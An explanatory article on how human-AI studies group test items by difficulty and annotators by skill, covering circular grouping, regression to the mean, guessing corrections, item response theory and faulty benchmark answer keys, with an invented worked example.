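# Grouping test questions by difficulty and annotators by skill in human-AI studies, and the error of circular grouping

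## What are difficulty bands and skill groups, and why do human-AI studies use them?

Human-AI studies usually compare how often people answer questions correctly alone and with an AI's help. Many also report this comparison separately for easy and hard questions, or for stronger and weaker participants. A difficulty band is a group of questions whose observed success rates fall in the same range. A skill group is a group of participants with similar measured competence. Researchers often have no direct measure of difficulty or competence, so they build the groups from people's answers, sometimes the same answers they then use to measure how much the AI helped. Using the same answers for both is called circular grouping, and it can make effects appear in the results that do not exist.

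A typical result comes from Riedl and Weidmann's *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2025), in which 667 people solved reasoning tasks with and without AI. Access to OpenAI's GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points, and access to Meta's weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. Riedl and Weidmann also concluded that AI helped particularly on difficult tasks and that people of lower ability gained the most. Riedl and Rosas later gave figures for difficulty in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026). People went from a wrong answer alone to a right answer with AI on 17–19% of the easiest items and 31–38% of the hardest, so assistance seems to have helped most on the hardest questions.

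Part of that gap may be arithmetic. Most people get easy questions right without help, which leaves few wrong answers for an AI to correct. If people alone get 80% of the easy questions right, no AI can turn more than 20% of the answers from wrong to right. The figures also leave out answers that change from right to wrong. Subtracting people's success rate without AI from their success rate with it is a cleaner measure because it counts changes in both directions.

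### The basic terms

An item is a question or case with a reference answer that researchers use to score responses. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a fact-checking study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), used 1,918 items, each a sentence written by Google's Gemini model with a reference label of accurate or inaccurate. An annotator is a person who answers or judges items, and an expert is an annotator with relevant training. Jain and colleagues recruited their annotators through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants, and screened them only for general competence, so these annotators did not count as experts.

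An arm is one condition of a study. Jain and colleagues used an unassisted arm, in which annotators did their own research online, and several assisted arms, in which annotators also saw material from an AI fact-checker. The effect of assistance is the success rate with AI minus the success rate without it, in percentage points. If annotators are right 60% of the time without the AI and 66% with it, the effect is +6 points.

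A study can put different people in the two arms or have the same people answer twice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) used the second design with 23 experienced quiz players. On one type of question, each team agreed on a guess without help, saw suggestions from two AI systems, and then gave a final answer, so every item had answers from the same team before and after AI help.

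"Success rate" has two meanings, and confusing them causes most problems with difficulty bands. The observed success rate is the share of recorded answers that were correct, for an item or for an annotator. The true success probability is the rate that would appear with unlimited answers. If four out of five annotators get an item right, its observed success rate is 80%, but its true success probability could easily be 65% or 90%. The observed rate is a noisy estimate of the true one, and the noise is large for single items because answers are expensive and each item gets few of them. Jain and colleagues had an average of 5.5 unassisted ratings per item. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected at least three per item in each arm. With three answers, an item can only score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

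### Why one average is not enough

The overall effect of assistance in a study is a weighted average of its effects in each group of items. If the groups make up shares w₁, w₂, … of the items, adding up to 1, and show effects of d₁, d₂, … points, the overall effect is w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …. Gains in some groups offset losses in others, and a large effect in a small group has little influence on the overall effect.

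The study by Shi and colleagues has both problems. They assembled 3,957 items from eight datasets, all on tasks related to AI safety, and scored the joint answer of a committee of three annotators. Unassisted committees were right on 62.5% of the items. Committees were right on 61.7% when annotators saw three candidate answers from an AI, each with a short rationale, and on 64.5% when an AI instead split the task into smaller parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. On these averages alone, assistance appears to make little difference.

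The results vary far too much between datasets for the overall average to represent them. Both kinds of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a dataset about bias and fairness. The candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points on a dataset of factual questions and by 6.2 points on one about deception by AI models. The bias dataset has 120 items, about 3% of the total, so a gain of 30 points there raises the overall figure by less than one point. The factual dataset has 300 items, and the loss there lowers the overall figure by about two points. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions do not establish what assistance caused.

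AI oversight, the work of checking AI output for errors and harmful behaviour, gives a more pressing reason to look at scores on subsets of questions. An overseer's average score matters less than the score on cases where mistakes do damage. One of the eight datasets asked annotators whether an AI agent's plan was safe. On detailed unsafe plans, unassisted committees were right 89.7% of the time. The figure fell to 81.2% with the candidate answers and to 84.9% with the divided task, while accuracy on safe plans went up. A tool with this effect may improve the average, but it would be a poor tool for an overseer.

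In oversight, people also tend to get the cases that the AI handles badly. The AI fact-checker of Jain and colleagues was right on 87.7% of all items, against 75.1% for individual human ratings, so people added little overall. But on the 280 items where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of annotators was right 71.3% of the time. It therefore makes sense to accept the AI's verdict where it is confident and have people judge the rest. Designers of such a system need to know whether assistance helps people on those 280 items, and the average over all 1,918 matters little for that purpose.

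The same reasoning applies to grouping people by skill. In *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation* (2025), three annotators extracted information from banks' public disclosures, alone and with two versions of an AI tool. With the better version, the annotator with by far the most experience with AI tools rose from 33.3% to 75.0% agreement with the reference answers. The annotator who knew the subject best, but had used such tools very little, fell from 72.9% to 66.7%. The researchers say three people are too few to support any general claim, but an employer deciding who should get the tool would want to know whether the pattern holds in a larger group.

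### Fixed attributes and observed performance

There are two ways to form the groups. The first uses an attribute that an item or a person has before the study begins. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer 396 questions from MMLU, a standard exam for language models, both alone and in conversation with an AI, and could compare results across mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Whether an agent's plan is safe or unsafe is also a fixed attribute, because the reference answer determines it. For people, the usual attributes are a degree, years of experience or a job title. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, researchers in Singapore grouped mammogram readers by career grade. With AI, the share of cancers that readers caught rose by 4.7 points for junior residents and 8.7 points for senior residents. For consultants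 it rose by 2.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.9 to 6.4, so the data do not establish that consultants improved.

Groups like these, based on a question's subject or a doctor's seniority, don't depend on the answers people give, so lucky guesses can't move a question or a doctor into a different group. But they capture difficulty and skill only roughly. Without AI, the senior residents in Singapore caught 55.4% of the cancers and the junior residents 56.9%, so the senior residents did, if anything, slightly worse on this measure. Subject is no better as a measure of difficulty, since physics includes some very easy questions.

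Many researchers therefore use observed performance instead. *Can Large Language Models Match MS Specialist Training?* compared AI models with master's students on 53 questions about multiple sclerosis, and banded the questions by how the students had done. A question was easy if at least 80% of the students got it right (33 questions), medium if 50–79% did (15) and hard if fewer than 50% did (5). Gor and colleagues used both the average accuracy of the human players and the accuracy of the AI systems to label each question as balanced, harder for humans, harder for AI or harder for both.

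Skill groups work the same way. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which 758 management consultants first did an assessment task without AI. In the product-development part of the experiment, the researchers split the consultants who later got access to GPT-4 into a top half and a bottom half by their scores on that first task, and reported a larger improvement for the bottom half. Riedl and Weidmann used a more elaborate method, item response theory, a family of statistical models in which the chance of a correct answer depends on both the person's ability and the item's difficulty. These models still estimate ability and difficulty from people's answers.

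Observed performance is much closer than fixed attributes to what researchers mean by "hard" and "weak", but unlike those attributes, it is affected by luck. A low score can reflect bad luck as well as real difficulty or lack of skill. If experts get an item right half of the time, there is a one-in-sixteen chance that four out of four answers will be wrong, which makes the item look like one that no expert can solve. Bad luck does not carry over to the next set of answers, so a group chosen for its low scores will tend to do better the second time even without help. This is called regression to the mean.

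### The worked example

In a real study, nobody knows the true effect of assistance in each difficulty band, so it is hard to tell how much of a reported effect comes from an error in the method. An invented study avoids this problem because whoever invents it sets the true effect.

Suppose that researchers have many thousands of items and a large pool of experts. Four experts answer each item without assistance, and four different experts answer it with an AI assistant. With only four answers in each arm, an item's observed success rate in either arm can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Four answers per arm is realistic, since Shi and colleagues had three and Jain and colleagues had 5.5.

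The items differ in difficulty, measured by each item's true success probability, p, which is the chance that an expert from the pool answers it correctly. The values of p follow a Beta(2,2) distribution, a smooth hump between 0 and 1 with height 6p(1 − p). The distribution is centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. Roughly 69% of the items have a p between 25% and 75%, with about 16% below that range and about 16% above it. Only about 3% are nearly impossible, with a p below 10%.

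The AI assistance has no effect on any item, so an item that experts get right 30% of the time alone is also one they get right 30% of the time with the AI. The effect is therefore zero in any group of items. This is a stronger condition than an average effect of zero, which could come from gains on some items and equal losses on others. Only the answers vary by chance. Each of the eight is an independent draw that is correct with probability p, so an unlucky set of answers in one arm doesn't affect the answers in the other.

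The researchers in this example see eight answers per item but not p. They want to know whether assistance helps more on hard items than on easy ones. Its true effect is zero points on both.

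## How are questions sorted into bands by expert success rates?

To compare hard items with easy ones, the researchers in the worked example judge each item's difficulty by how many of the four unassisted experts got it right, because they can't observe its true success probability, p. They have to make several choices to turn those counts into difficulty bands, and different choices can put the same item in different bands.

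### Collecting the answers

Researchers first choose whose answers to use, because difficulty depends on who is answering. A question about drug interactions may be easy for pharmacists and close to impossible for lawyers. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) defines an item's difficulty as the share of a reference group that gets it wrong. Its reference group is a set of language models, but the same definition can be applied to people. The reference group should resemble the people the study is about.

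Some researchers borrow success rates from an earlier test instead of collecting new ones. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), a study of AI help for people answering quiz questions, took its questions from published German cognitive tests. A question counted as easy if more than 60% of the test's norm population had answered it correctly. Norm populations are usually large, so their success rates contain little noise. But the study used English translations, and a translated question may be easier or harder than the original.

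The answers used to sort questions should also be unassisted. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, 90 medical students diagnosed six cases. The researchers measured each case's difficulty by the students' average accuracy, which ranged from 28% to 91% across cases. Sixty of the students had a prompt or a checklist, so these rates mix aided and unaided work.

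Finally, the answers should be independent. Experts who confer tend to make the same mistakes, so four answers from such a group may carry little more information than one. In the study by Gor and colleagues, each quiz team agreed on a single guess, which counts as one answer however many players contributed.

### Correcting for guessing

On a multiple-choice item, some of the correct answers are lucky guesses, which raise the observed success rate. Suppose that a share k of the experts know the answer and the rest pick blindly among m options. The success rate to expect, r, is then

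r = k + (1 − k)/m

and solving for k gives the corrected rate:

k = (r − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

With four options, correcting for guessing lowers an observed rate of 50% to 33%, and a rate of 25% to zero. The correction matters most when a study mixes formats. An observed rate of 60% stays at 60% on a question with a written answer, but falls to 47% with four options and to 20% on a yes-or-no question. If every question has the same number of options, the correction leaves their order unchanged and changes only what the thresholds mean. The quiz questions in *Sensing What Surveys Miss* had five options each, so the 60% threshold corresponds to a corrected rate of 50%.

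The formula assumes that people either know the answer or guess blindly. Real experts often rule out one or two options first, so their guesses are better than chance. They can also do worse than chance when a wrong option is attractive. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 hundreds of licensing-exam questions with data on how examinees had done, and asked it to describe what made the hard ones hard. It identified misleading details as a source of difficulty in both of the exams they studied. One of the hardest questions describes a very drowsy patient who has been binge drinking. Her appearance suggests that doctors should protect her airway, but her gag reflex is intact and the right answer is to give fluids.

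When people choose the right option less often than chance, the corrected rate is negative, and researchers usually set it to zero. The correction also magnifies noise. If four people answer a four-option question, the corrected rate can be −33%, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so one lucky guess raises the rate by 33 percentage points instead of 25. In the worked example, experts write their answers instead of choosing from a list, so the researchers can use the raw rates.

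### Choosing the cut points

Many studies use fixed thresholds. Gor and colleagues called a question hard if fewer than 40% of the answers were correct, medium from 40% to 70%, and easy above 70%. They labelled a question "harder for AI" if humans beat the AI by more than 20 points. A question that 75% of people answer correctly is easy by their thresholds but medium in the multiple sclerosis study, where easy questions start at 80%. Fixed thresholds keep the same meaning across sets of items, but they can leave some bands almost empty. The multiple sclerosis study had only five questions in its hard band.

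The alternative is to rank the items by difficulty and cut the ranking into groups of equal size. Xiong and colleagues used five groups, and *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used ten. *A Machine Learning Model Based on Global Mammographic Radiomic Features* ranked 280 normal mammograms by the share of 137 trainee readers who wrongly suspected cancer, then kept only the hardest 70 and the easiest 70. Dropping the middle half separates the two groups more clearly but gives no information about ordinary cases. Groups of equal size can give estimates of similar precision, but their labels are relative, so the hardest fifth of an easy exam may not be hard.

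When each item has only a few answers, many items tie, so dividing them into equal groups is often impossible. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) collected three human answers to each of 200 Dutch word puzzles. Nobody solved 43 of the puzzles, one person solved 47, two people solved 53, and all three solved 57. The 43 unsolved puzzles can't be ranked by difficulty from these counts, so no cut point can fall within that group.

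In the worked example, the researchers call an item hard if at most one of its four unassisted answers is correct, medium if two are, and easy if three or four are. Given how p varies across the items, 37% of them fall in the hard band, 26% in the medium band and 37% in the easy band.

### How often an item lands in the wrong band

An item with a true success probability of exactly 50% belongs in the medium band, but four experts' answers put it there only 6 times in 16, or 38% of the time. The four answers can come out in 16 equally likely ways. One of these has no correct answers and four have exactly one, so the item lands in the hard band 5 times in 16, or 31% of the time. It lands in the easy band equally often.

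Using more experts reduces the error, but how much depends on the cut point. The table gives the chance that this item looks hard under two definitions, one with a cut point far from the item's true value and one with a cut point close to it.

| Experts per item | Gap between possible rates | Looks hard if the cut is "25% or less" | Looks hard if the cut is "below 40%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 points | 31% | 31% |
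| 10 | 10 points | 5.5% | 17% |
| 20 | 5 points | 2.1% | 13% |

The standard error of an observed success rate, its typical distance from the true rate p, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n experts. For an item with a true rate of 50%, it is 25 points with four experts, 16 with ten and 11 with twenty. Twenty experts are therefore enough to tell this item from a 25% item most of the time, but not to place it reliably above a band boundary at 40%. Even with 100 experts, the observed rate has a 1.8% chance of falling below 40%.

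A fixed threshold can put a question in the wrong band when only a few experts answer it. If each expert has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, three answers and a cut at 40% will put it in the hard band half of the time, because either zero or one correct answer out of three gives a rate below 40%.

In the worked example, experts have a true success probability above 50% on about 16% of the items in the hard band. With 20 answers per item and a cut at 25%, that share would be 0.6%.

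### Item response theory

Counting correct answers works well when similar groups of experts answer every item, but it can mislead when the groups differ in skill. If half of a strong group gets item A right and half of a weak group gets item B right, both items have an observed success rate of 50%, even though A is harder.

Item response theory deals with this by estimating people's skill and items' difficulty together. Its simplest form is the Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960. The model uses odds instead of probabilities. The odds of success are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. Taking the logarithm gives the log-odds, which are 0 for a 50% chance, about 1.1 for 75% and about −1.1 for 25%. In the Rasch model, the log-odds equal skill minus difficulty:

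log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

Here P is the chance that the person answers the item correctly, θ is the person's skill and b is the item's difficulty. Solving the equation for P gives P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)). When skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. One extra unit of skill raises it to 73%, and two extra units raise it to 88%. P depends only on the difference between skill and difficulty, so researchers have to fix a zero point, often the average skill.

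To fit the model, a computer program searches for the skills and difficulties that make the recorded answers most probable. Suppose it finds that the strong group has a skill of 1 and the weak group a skill of −1. Since each group got its item right half the time, A's difficulty is 1 and B's is −1. An expert of average skill would have a 27% chance of getting A right and a 73% chance of getting B right.

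The program can only compare the two groups if something connects them, such as a few items that both answered. In the Dutch puzzles, the connection is two people who answered all 200, scoring 49.5% and 61.0%. Seven others each answered a block of 20 or 40, so a puzzle's count of correct answers out of three depends partly on who got its block. Van Noord and Voors grouped the puzzles by these raw counts, but the two people who answered everything would let a Rasch model estimate how much of a low score in one block was due to a weak solver. If everyone answers every item, the Rasch model needs no such adjustment and ranks the items in the same order as simple counting.

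These advantages depend on several assumptions. The model assumes that a single number describes each person's skill, so it fits poorly if some doctors are good at cardiology and bad at dermatology while others are the reverse. It also assumes that answers are independent once skill and difficulty are known, that a gain in skill raises the log-odds of a correct answer equally on every question, and that someone with very little skill has almost no chance of answering correctly.

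Extended versions relax the last two assumptions. One gives each item a steepness, which sets how sharply success rises with skill. Another adds a floor for guessing, c, so that the chance of success is c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^−(θ − b)). This follows the same logic as the correction for guessing, with the Rasch formula in place of k. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used the formula with c for some of its data.

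Extra parameters need more data, and they may not describe anything stable. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fitted such models to language models' answers to the same questions in several languages. On a set of mathematics problems, a question's steepness in one language had an average correlation of only 0.10 with its steepness in another. The researchers concluded that steepness mostly reflects how a question is worded in a particular language.

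Item response theory does not make up for a shortage of answers either. Suppose four experts answer an item, and each has a 50% chance of getting it right. Even if their skills were known exactly, the item's estimated difficulty would have a standard error of one unit, and an error of that size moves the estimated chance of success from 50% to 27% or 73%. If all four answers are wrong, the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. Bayesian versions avoid this by assuming in advance how difficulty is spread across items, which pulls extreme estimates towards the middle.

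### Expert opinion, time and text

Researchers can also measure difficulty without counting correct answers, most simply by asking experts how hard each question looks. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), a study of AI-assisted test-taking, two experts rated each question from 1 to 5 and discussed their disagreements. The researchers then spread questions of similar difficulty evenly across two sets. This method takes little effort, but experts can misjudge what other people find hard. *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty* (2025) found only moderate correlations between professors' estimates for the same exam questions.

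Experts can judge difficulty much better when they know a competition well. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) compared expert difficulty levels for 360 problems from the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for undergraduates, with contestants' scores and found a correlation of 0.80.

Difficulty can also be measured by completion time, especially for long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, orders software tasks by how long skilled people need to complete them. This distinguishes a ten-minute task from a ten-hour one even if experts eventually finish both. Time is a less useful measure for short questions, since a person can fall for a misleading detail in seconds, and it still depends on who counts as skilled.

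Predicting difficulty from a question's text would need no human answers for new questions, but so far it works only moderately well. Xiong and colleagues asked AI models to judge the difficulty of exam questions whose results they had not seen. Claude Opus 5 did best. Its judgments had a correlation with actual difficulty of 0.44 on 201 questions from the American licensing exam for physicians and 0.49 on 158 questions from the exam for physician assistants. Earlier text-based systems had reached 0.25 to 0.32 on the physicians' exam. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) reports correlations between −0.14 and 0.14 for American school mathematics when researchers simply asked models what percentage of students would succeed.

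In the worked example, the correlation between an item's observed success rate and its true success probability is √(n/(n + 4)) for n experts, which is 0.71 for four experts and 0.45 for one. By this rough comparison, Claude's judgements are about as informative as having one expert answer each item.

Question text can predict difficulty better in other subjects. Razavi and Powers, cited by Xiong and colleagues, had a language model rate primary-school mathematics and reading items on features that experts had helped to choose, then predicted difficulty from the ratings. Their predictions reached correlations of up to 0.87. But a method that works on one set of items may fail on another. Helzerman and colleagues trained a small language model to sort competition problems into difficulty levels. Its accuracy was 42–57% on problems from the benchmark it had trained on, and 29–37% on problems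 from a different one.

Difficulty estimates can also rank questions well but leave a band empty. On the physicians' exam, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol placed no question above the 68th percentile of difficulty, so a researcher who used its estimates unadjusted would have no questions in the hardest fifth.

### Do people and AI models find the same questions hard?

AI models can answer thousands of questions at little cost, so researchers may use their success rates in place of people's. Easy2Hard-Bench, an early large-scale attempt to give questions numerical difficulty scores, used both kinds of data. Three of its six datasets rely on human results. For mathematics competitions, Ding and colleagues used the published percentage of students who solved each problem. For programming problems and chess puzzles, they used Glicko-2, a rating system from chess. They treated each attempt as a game between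 a person and a problem, so a problem's rating rises when a strong player fails to solve it. For the other three datasets, on school mathematics, science and common sense, they used item response theory to convert the answers of thousands of language models into difficulty scores.

To check the scores based on models, Ding's team showed people pairs of questions and asked which was harder, with five people voting on each pair. The scores agreed with the majority on 94% of pairs in school mathematics, 74% in science and 73% in common sense, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. According to Kordi and colleagues, Ding's team searched for the subset of models whose rankings best matched human judgements, which would inflate these figures if the same judgements were used for both the search and the check. The test also measured which question people thought was harder, not how often people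 got each one right.

Later results depend heavily on the method and on the choice of models. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, had 20 people compare 70 pairs of questions. Their own method, which rates a question as harder when capable models fail it, agreed with the human consensus on 90% of the pairs. Counting how many of the 30 models had failed each question gave 63% agreement, and the Rasch model gave 50%, the level expected by chance. The Rasch result is odd because the Rasch model and simple counting should give the same order when every model answers every question. The gap probably comes from ties or from how the researchers fitted the model.

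The mix of models mattered just as much. Zhang and colleagues' method rated 58% of the questions as extremely easy when the pool had only large models, and over 30% as impossible when it had only small or medium ones. Its agreement with people fell to between 39% and 64% when all the models were of similar size.

A stricter test compares models' success with people's actual success. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treated 21 language models as a class of students and used the Rasch model to estimate how difficult each question was for them. The correlation with difficulty for human test-takers was 0.39 for mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, about 0.3 for two sets of reading and language questions, and 0.13 for the physicians' exam. More than 300 medical students had answered each question on the physicians' exam, so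 the standard error of each question's success rate is below 3 percentage points, which is too small for noise in the human data to explain the low correlation.

A better explanation is that almost all the questions were easy for the models. Of the third of the medical questions that were hardest for people, 70% were each solved by more than 90% of the models. When nearly every model gets a question right, the models' success rate is almost no help in predicting whether people struggle with it. The newest model in the pool was GPT-5, so a pool of current models would probably separate the questions even less.

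*RIDE* (2025) reports a moderate correlation of −0.52 between expert difficulty ratings of mathematics problems and models' average accuracy, meaning that models do worse on problems rated harder. Kordi and colleagues used the answers of more than 4,000 models per dataset and found mostly weak correlations with question length, school grade and other common stand-ins for human difficulty. Some correlations changed direction between datasets, such as the one between the number of reasoning steps and difficulty for models, which was 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. But none of these stand-ins is a human success rate, so the study by Li and colleagues is better evidence about where people fail.

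Agreement between human and model accuracy looks much stronger when researchers average over whole categories. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), the correlation was 0.89 across categories of everyday reasoning questions, but agreement on individual items within a category was only moderate. Averaging removes much of the noise and hides differences between items, so a correlation between categories can't justify using models to sort individual items into bands.

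Models and people can also agree on which questions are harder over a wide range of difficulty, yet disagree among the hardest ones. Helzerman and colleagues tested six models on the Putnam problems, and the models' accuracy stayed roughly flat across the three expert difficulty levels, while people's scores fell as expected. A narrow range of difficulty tends to weaken any correlation, but the expert levels still correlated strongly with the human scores.

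Models and people can also fail for different reasons. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, but models scored close to chance at every level on their weak topics. Those questions were apparently hard for the models because of their topic, regardless of level.

The Dutch word puzzles show that difficulty for people and difficulty for a strong recent model can differ widely. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95% of the puzzles that all three people had solved and 72.5% of the 43 that none of them had. Some of those 43 were probably solvable by people too, because if 30% of Dutch speakers can solve a puzzle, three chosen at random will all fail it about a third of the time.

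## Does a low expert success rate mean that a question is hard?

A question's observed success rate can be low by chance, but even a low true success probability doesn't prove that the question is hard. Experts can also be marked wrong because the reference answer is wrong, the wording has two reasonable readings, specialists legitimately disagree about the answer, or the question is outside their field. Grouping questions by expert success rate puts these questions in the same band as the truly hard ones.

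*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) gives two examples from GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Neither problem is difficult, but a sensible answer to either can be marked wrong. In the first, two neighbours each eat four apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. The correct answer is 240, but the reference answer is 150. In the second, a carriage ride costs $15 for the first paid hour, and each hour after that is "twice the cost". Three paid hours come to $75 if each later hour costs $30, and to $105 if the price keeps doubling. The reference answer is $75, so people who choose the other reading get no credit.

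### How much of the hardest band can be faulty?

Suppose that 5% of all items have a wrong reference answer, or a wrong key for short, and that competent experts almost always "fail" them. A researcher then puts the 15% of items with the lowest success rates in the hard band. If every wrong-key item lands there, these items make up 5/15 of the band, or one third, although they are only one in twenty overall. More generally,

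share of the band with wrong keys = πc/f

where π is the share of all items with wrong keys, c is the share of those items that land in the band, and f is the share of all items in the band. One third is the maximum in this example because c cannot exceed 1. The 5% is a realistic figure. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, cite an estimate that about 5% of GSM8K's questions are invalid.

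In the worked example, every answer key is correct. If 5% of the items had wrong keys that no expert matched, those items would make up 12% of the hard band and 27% of the items that all four experts failed. A stricter definition of "hard" raises this share because it excludes a larger proportion of the items with correct keys than of those with wrong keys.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that computer-vision models have to label. People had relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, so Guo could check which of the original labels were wrong. By the main relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The figure was 28% for the quarter of the images that one standard model misclassified, and 61% for the 1,892 images that all 66 models in the main group misclassified. Only 11% of those 1,892 images were correctly labelled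 and showed a single object, as a researcher looking for hard images would want.

By the formula above, those 1,892 images included only about a fifth of all the wrongly labelled images, because for most wrong labels at least one model gave the same answer as the label. Most items in a difficulty band can therefore be faulty even when most faulty items are outside it. Guo's test-takers were AI models, but a person who names the object correctly is also marked wrong when the label is wrong.

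Programming tasks have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults in their automatic tests or descriptions. In one task, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. Three experts had vetted each task before the benchmark's release.

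*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that items reviewers had flagged for errors in MMLU, an exam for language models, had an average difficulty of +1.86, compared with −0.10 for the rest. In a Rasch model, that difference would lower an average test-taker's chance of success from 52% to 13%.

Some questions with the lowest success rates are sound, however. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models on statistics exams, checked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. Two had wrong answer keys. The others were difficult, needed an image, or referred to another question that the models could not see.

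### What wrong keys do to the measured effect

Wrong keys can hide a benefit when the AI is right. Take a hard band in which one third of the items have wrong keys. On the sound items, experts succeed 20% of the time alone and 50% of the time with the AI, an effect of +30 points. On the wrong-key items, unassisted experts match the key 10% of the time, by making the same mistake as whoever wrote it. The AI gives the correct answer, the experts accept it, and the researchers mark all of them wrong. The success rate falls from 10% to 0%, an effect of −10 points. For the whole band, the measured effect is

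⅔ × 30 − ⅓ × 10 = 16.7 points

The measured effect is just over half the effect on the sound items, even though the AI improved people's answers on both kinds of item. If the AI raised success on the sound items by only 5 points, the measured effect would be zero.

The opposite error can occur if an AI learned the faulty answers in training. Its help could then raise people's scores on faulty items while making their answers worse. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included details that were in the software's release notes but not in the task description. Land and Bikel found a model whose answers matched 78% of the wrong keys they detected, compared with 38% for similar models. They could not tell whether it had been trained on the benchmark or its developers had tuned it too closely to such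 tests.

In the worked example, assistance doesn't change the chance of any particular answer, so wrong answer keys would lower the scores equally in both arms and leave the effect at zero.

### Finding faulty items from patterns of answers

Reviewing thousands of items by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers look for statistical signs of faulty items. Truong and colleagues assume that a test's total score summarizes ability well. If it does, models that do well on the rest of the test should be more likely to get any given item right, and the items should correlate positively with one another. An item with low or negative correlations is suspect.

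Truong and colleagues applied this test to nine benchmarks and had reviewers examine the 50 most suspect items in each. On the benchmark where the test was most accurate, 84% of those items had real faults. The faults included wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording and grading errors, such as a program that accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". On GSM8K, the reviewer found 16 faulty questions that an earlier revision had missed. Such faults can change conclusions. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before revision and second from the top afterwards.

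Land and Bikel test more directly whether stronger models agree with the key more often or less often than weaker ones. They used the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Their version of item response theory adds a ceiling, d, which is the chance that an extremely strong model matches the key:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Here a is the item's steepness, and the other symbols mean the same as before. Land and Bikel fit each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. They flag the item if d = 0 fits better, because that means agreement with the key falls as ability rises.

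Land and Bikel flagged 874 items this way. Of these, 81% had a wrong answer key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items they did not flag. Among the 200 most suspect items, excluding matters of taste, 95% had wrong keys. These percentages rely mainly on another AI model's judgments (GPT-5.4), although Land and Bikel also read the items with the strongest signals.

Both methods fail on the items that look hardest. If every model fails an item, its scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. Land and Bikel removed 27 such items before fitting their model and read them separately. By their account, 22 had wrong answer keys and the other five had no single best answer, so none of the 27 was simply hard. All of them asked which of several responses was best, so the result may differ for exam questions with factual answers.

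The methods also flag sound questions. On a well-designed trick question, weak models guess at random while stronger ones choose the same tempting wrong answer, and a wrong answer key produces the same pattern. Land and Bikel attribute six flags among 165 graduate-level science questions to this, assuming the expert-written keys were right. Truong and colleagues' method can flag a sound question that needs a different skill from the rest of the test. A flag is therefore a reason to review a question, but not enough on its own to justify changing the key.

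Four experts per item are far too few for either method. Truong and colleagues recommend using answers from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations. Of the 100 items that Land and Bikel's method flagged most strongly, 98% had wrong answer keys when it used all 114 models, but only 71% did when it used seven. Researchers running a human study would have to give their items to many AI models and then review the flagged items by hand.

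Even careful reviewers disagree about what counts as a fault. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, five software developers flagged 34.1% of the tasks, while AI agents working with a human researcher flagged 27.4%. The two reviews agreed in 74% of cases.

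### Grouping by expert agreement

In some fields, the only reference answer is what experts think. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, recommend grouping questions in these fields by agreement, the share of experts who chose the majority answer. They assume that the majority answer is the key. If 60% of experts choose it, another expert from the same population has a 60% chance of matching it, so even an excellent expert is likely to score about 60% on questions like this.

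They checked this prediction on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists voted on whether each image showed various conditions, and three other radiologists answered the same questions. The three averaged 63% accuracy on questions where the five split three to two and 95% where the five were unanimous.

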